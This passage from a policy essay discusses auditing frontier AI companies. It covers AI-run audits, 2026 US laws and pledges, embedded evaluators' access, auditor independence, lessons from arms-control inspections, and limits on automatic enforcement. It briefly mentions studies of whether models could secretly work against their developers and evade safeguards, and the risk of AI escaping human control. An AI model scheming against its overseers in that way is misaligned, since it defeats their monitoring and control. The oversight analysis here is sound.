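Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, so that they apply the same method to every company and notice changes quickly. Other people should be able to audit the automated methods. AI could also summarise material too sensitive for auditors to read directly. But Brundage and colleagues would keep some loosely structured testing by people, which can find faults nobody thought to look for. They also warn that automation may not make audits cheaper, because auditors may spend the savings on more computing power.

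The auditor in this scheme is always an organisation. A lead auditor coordinates the specialists and takes responsibility for the conclusions. Certificates should stop applying automatically when something important changes, such as the model or its safety settings, so software could suspend a certificate, although only an accountable organisation could issue one.

### What laws and pledges require

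By early December 2026, several American laws and pledges called for outside auditors.

| Measure | Status | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Annual independent audits of compliance from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Law | A system for certifying independent verification organisations by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Law | A public register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity |
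| White House accord | Voluntary | An external auditor for each company by the end of December 2026, and minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's pledge | Voluntary | Embedded evaluators with the right to publish |
| OpenAI's programme | Voluntary | Assessors from four outside organisations |

Tam gives the Illinois date in *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules, and adds that bills in Congress would require independent audits but haven't become law. Stan (2026) gives the certification date for SB 813 in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. SB 813 became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

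The two California laws seem to regulate auditors without requiring AI companies to hire them. On 18 November, an expert group recommended going further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists mandatory outside oversight among the new proposals, along with state safety standards and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (CalMatters) adds that the state would license auditors and could revoke licences. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and show that they can shut their models down. In the case of the unapproved training run, the state could then order the company to stop. But these are only recommendations, and legislators could not introduce bills until they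 returned on 7 December.

The White House accord dates from September and covers Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia. Its deadlines came from a meeting on 3 December. According to the White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the companies also committed to publishing, by the end of December, a plan for technical controls that monitor their models' alignment. AI would probably do much of that monitoring, but the companies would run it themselves.

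No published summary of these measures mentions a rule for audits done by AI. A certified organisation might therefore be able to hand most of the work to a language model without breaking any rule, but a regulator might also reject the result after a dispute. Legislators could prevent this uncertainty by requiring auditors to disclose in AB 1405's register which model and version they use, who supplies it, and how it performed on planted violations. Certifying only the organisation would reveal little about its audits if it could change the model afterwards.

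### How much access the embedded evaluators have

In September, Amodei promised that evaluators embedded at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic may redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information from the evaluators' reports, but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor quoted by Krywko, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

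Altman promised that evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. In November, the company named the first four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will make two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
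- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its findings.

In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), researchers said that OpenAI's embedded assessment arrangement was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

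On this description, the programme falls short of AAL-3, which requires interviews with all relevant staff and continuous access to messages about safety. The approved list makes the unapproved training run especially hard to investigate, because the engineer who started it may be the only person who can explain it, and she could not talk to the assessor without her employer's knowledge.

### When the audited company pays

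An auditor that hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the company it audits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. METR's Rif Saurous described the same "soft pressure" to California senators, according to CalMatters.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted, and this is the usual warning against letting companies choose their own auditors. Suppose five auditors each have an independent 80% chance of finding a model's serious fault. If the company can try all five and publish the most favourable report, the chance that at least one misses the fault is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If someone else assigns one auditor at random, the chance of a miss is 20%. Shopping among human auditors is slow and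 risky because each audit takes weeks and involves people who could report the shopping, whereas a company with copies of five AI auditors could try them all overnight.

California's experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself. This would stop companies from shopping for auditors, but a company might still pay the one it is assigned. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the same organisation wants companies and governments to pay into a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed.

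Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other industries often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees as the danger mark. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies in the White House accord, each paying the same, would get about 17% from each and exceed both. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15%, and eleven to stay below 10%. There may not be that many advanced AI developers, so a common pool looks more practical than a cap. (Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, and so have an interest in how this market develops.)

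Auditors can be tied to a company by friendship as well as money. Chiodo told Krywko that embedded auditors get a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. AI auditors have an advantage here because an inspectorate can start a fresh copy for each audit, but each copy may still be too willing to accept the company's explanations.

A law that requires audits doesn't guarantee good ones. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong laws can prevent audits that are only for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replies that organisations tend to do the minimum when they act only to satisfy the law. The center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. This could easily happen with AI auditors. If the law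 required only a yearly report, a company could comply by using the cheapest model able to write one.

### When the company also supplies the auditor's model

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used OpenAI's model to study OpenAI's agents, with about $400,000 of credit from OpenAI. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for the cost of an entire AAL-1 audit, including staff. Few non-profit evaluators could pay that much for every incident, so a company that provides free credit also helps determine how much evidence the auditor can read.

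The supplier can also change the model during an audit, keep filters that block part of the work, or stop providing the model. If the auditor runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may be able to see which files interest the investigators.

A law could require the auditor's main model to come from a developer that isn't under audit, and the auditor's budget to come from the common pool. That developer would have no direct interest in the result, but it might benefit from a finding against a competitor. Running an open-weight model on a public computer would avoid both problems, though the model would usually be less capable. California's experts want to fund CalCompute, the state's planned public cloud, with a surcharge on the fees companies pay to auditors. CalCompute might be a good place to run such an auditor, though this isn't part of their recommendation.

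For important findings, the inspectorate could use an open model to check what a rival's stronger model finds. The audited company would then have less reason to dismiss the finding as a competitor's work, and it could rerun the open model on the same evidence.

### Inspectors between states

States that make a treaty must decide whose inspectors to use. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the countries nearly always inspected each other, and an international institution supplied the inspectors 4.9% of the time. In treaties among many countries, an international institution supplied them 47.4% of the time. Many states would find it hard to organise hundreds of mutual inspections, and a neutral body's findings are harder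 to dismiss as political.

Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Remote monitoring suits AI auditors, which could watch continuously so that human inspectors visit only when something looks wrong. This might also make recruitment easier, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues put international inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But an inspectorate would still need a few people who can judge its AI auditor, and the companies most want to hire those same people.

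The right to challenge a finding has received less attention than the right to inspect. Researchers at an AI safety hackathon coded 128 arms-control agreements for inspection powers, reporting duties and the means to contest a finding. Inspection powers and reporting duties tended to rise together, while the means to contest a finding lagged behind. Agreements among many countries offered more consultation but weaker inspection than agreements between two. This is modest evidence, because counting clauses doesn't show how states used them, but it fits the history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections that the five recognised nuclear powers largely avoid. India called the treaty discriminatory, refused to join and built nuclear weapons.

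AI auditors could make this imbalance worse. A state that thinks a human inspector made a mistake can question him, but if the finding comes from a model that only two countries know how to build, most other states won't be able to tell whether it is sound. They should at least have the right to rerun the auditor on the same files, with experts of their own choice. The treaty would also have to specify what happens if the second run produces a different result, because AI auditors are not always consistent.

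In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew attention to a call for states to explore a new international institution that would "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (dpa-AFX). On the same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control. The UN's scientific panel on AI came closest to proposing AI auditors. *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* (Wright, 2026) reports that the panel called for "AI-based monitoring" to catch misbehaviour that people might miss, and for reliable ways to shut a system down.

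Guterres' list doesn't include a power to punish or to order a halt. The institution could convene the states, but they would have to agree on what to do. The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, can both veto enforcement measures in the Security Council.

### When everyone believes the inspectors

In his essay on Iran, Brundage describes inspections that worked but did not prevent the country from being bombed. The IAEA had broad access and a reputation for neutrality, and he thinks almost nobody doubted its main conclusions.

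The inspectors had established facts about uranium, but the dispute was partly about intentions. The American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. An AI auditor would have the same limit. It might show that a state has trained a model that can attack power grids, but rivals who accept that finding could still disagree about whether the state plans an attack or is testing its own defences.

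Brundage nevertheless supports an IAEA for AI, because states share some interests. Hardly anyone wants AI to escape human control or to make biological weapons easier to build. Regular audits could reassure each state that its rivals are taking basic precautions, so it would be under less pressure to abandon its own. Audits would help much less with a state that has decided to break the rules.

He is also concerned about speed. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having a bomb, which left time to negotiate. He thinks some dangerous changes in AI might take only hours, minutes or even seconds. The worst activities may turn out to need months, but a committee could not meet in time to respond to a change that takes an hour.

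### A signature or an automatic trigger

A treaty or law could require a named person to sign every finding before anyone acts on it. That person could answer questions, explain doubtful evidence and lose their licence for carelessness. Brundage and colleagues cite research in which financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign them. A signature would also prevent a government from blaming a machine for a confrontation the government started.

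But people can sign reports they haven't checked. A signatory who spent an hour on the Hugging Face analysts' thousand or more pages would have read about 20 of them. Signatories should therefore have to state which evidence they examined themselves. Auditors might also refuse to work on the most dangerous systems for fear of being sued. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as either the auditor or the developer, or both, can still be held liable for harm.

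Alternatively, a rule could let a measurement trigger a response without anyone's approval. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour this for inspections. Under existing treaties, states can demand an inspection of a suspected violator, but they rarely do so when the suspect has a powerful ally. If unusual computing activity triggered the inspection automatically, no government would have to make the accusation. The suspected state could still refuse to admit the inspectors, but everyone would know it had refused.

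When responses are automatic, false alarms interrupt legitimate work. If a data centre has one false alarm a week and pauses for six hours each time, it loses 312 hours a year, or 3.6% of its time. If each pause lasts three days while officials consider the matter, it loses 43%. Few states would accept the second arrangement, and a rival that learned how to set off the alarm could use it to disrupt the data centre. A cheat can also avoid triggering a response by staying just below the threshold.

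Whether an auditor can act without human approval should depend on how easily people can undo the action. It could save logs, request an inspection or suspend a certificate on its own, since a false alarm would do little lasting damage. It could also pause a single suspicious job for a few hours. A named person should have to approve any longer pause, as well as any fine, sanction or public accusation. For the unapproved training run, this would mean an automatic pause on the first day, then a signed order to extend it if the company had no good explanation.

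The pause should end automatically unless someone renews it, so that an official who does nothing doesn't shut down a company. But a government under pressure from a powerful company could then let a justified pause lapse by doing nothing. To make this harder, the law could require the official to publish a signed explanation whenever a pause ends without an inspection.
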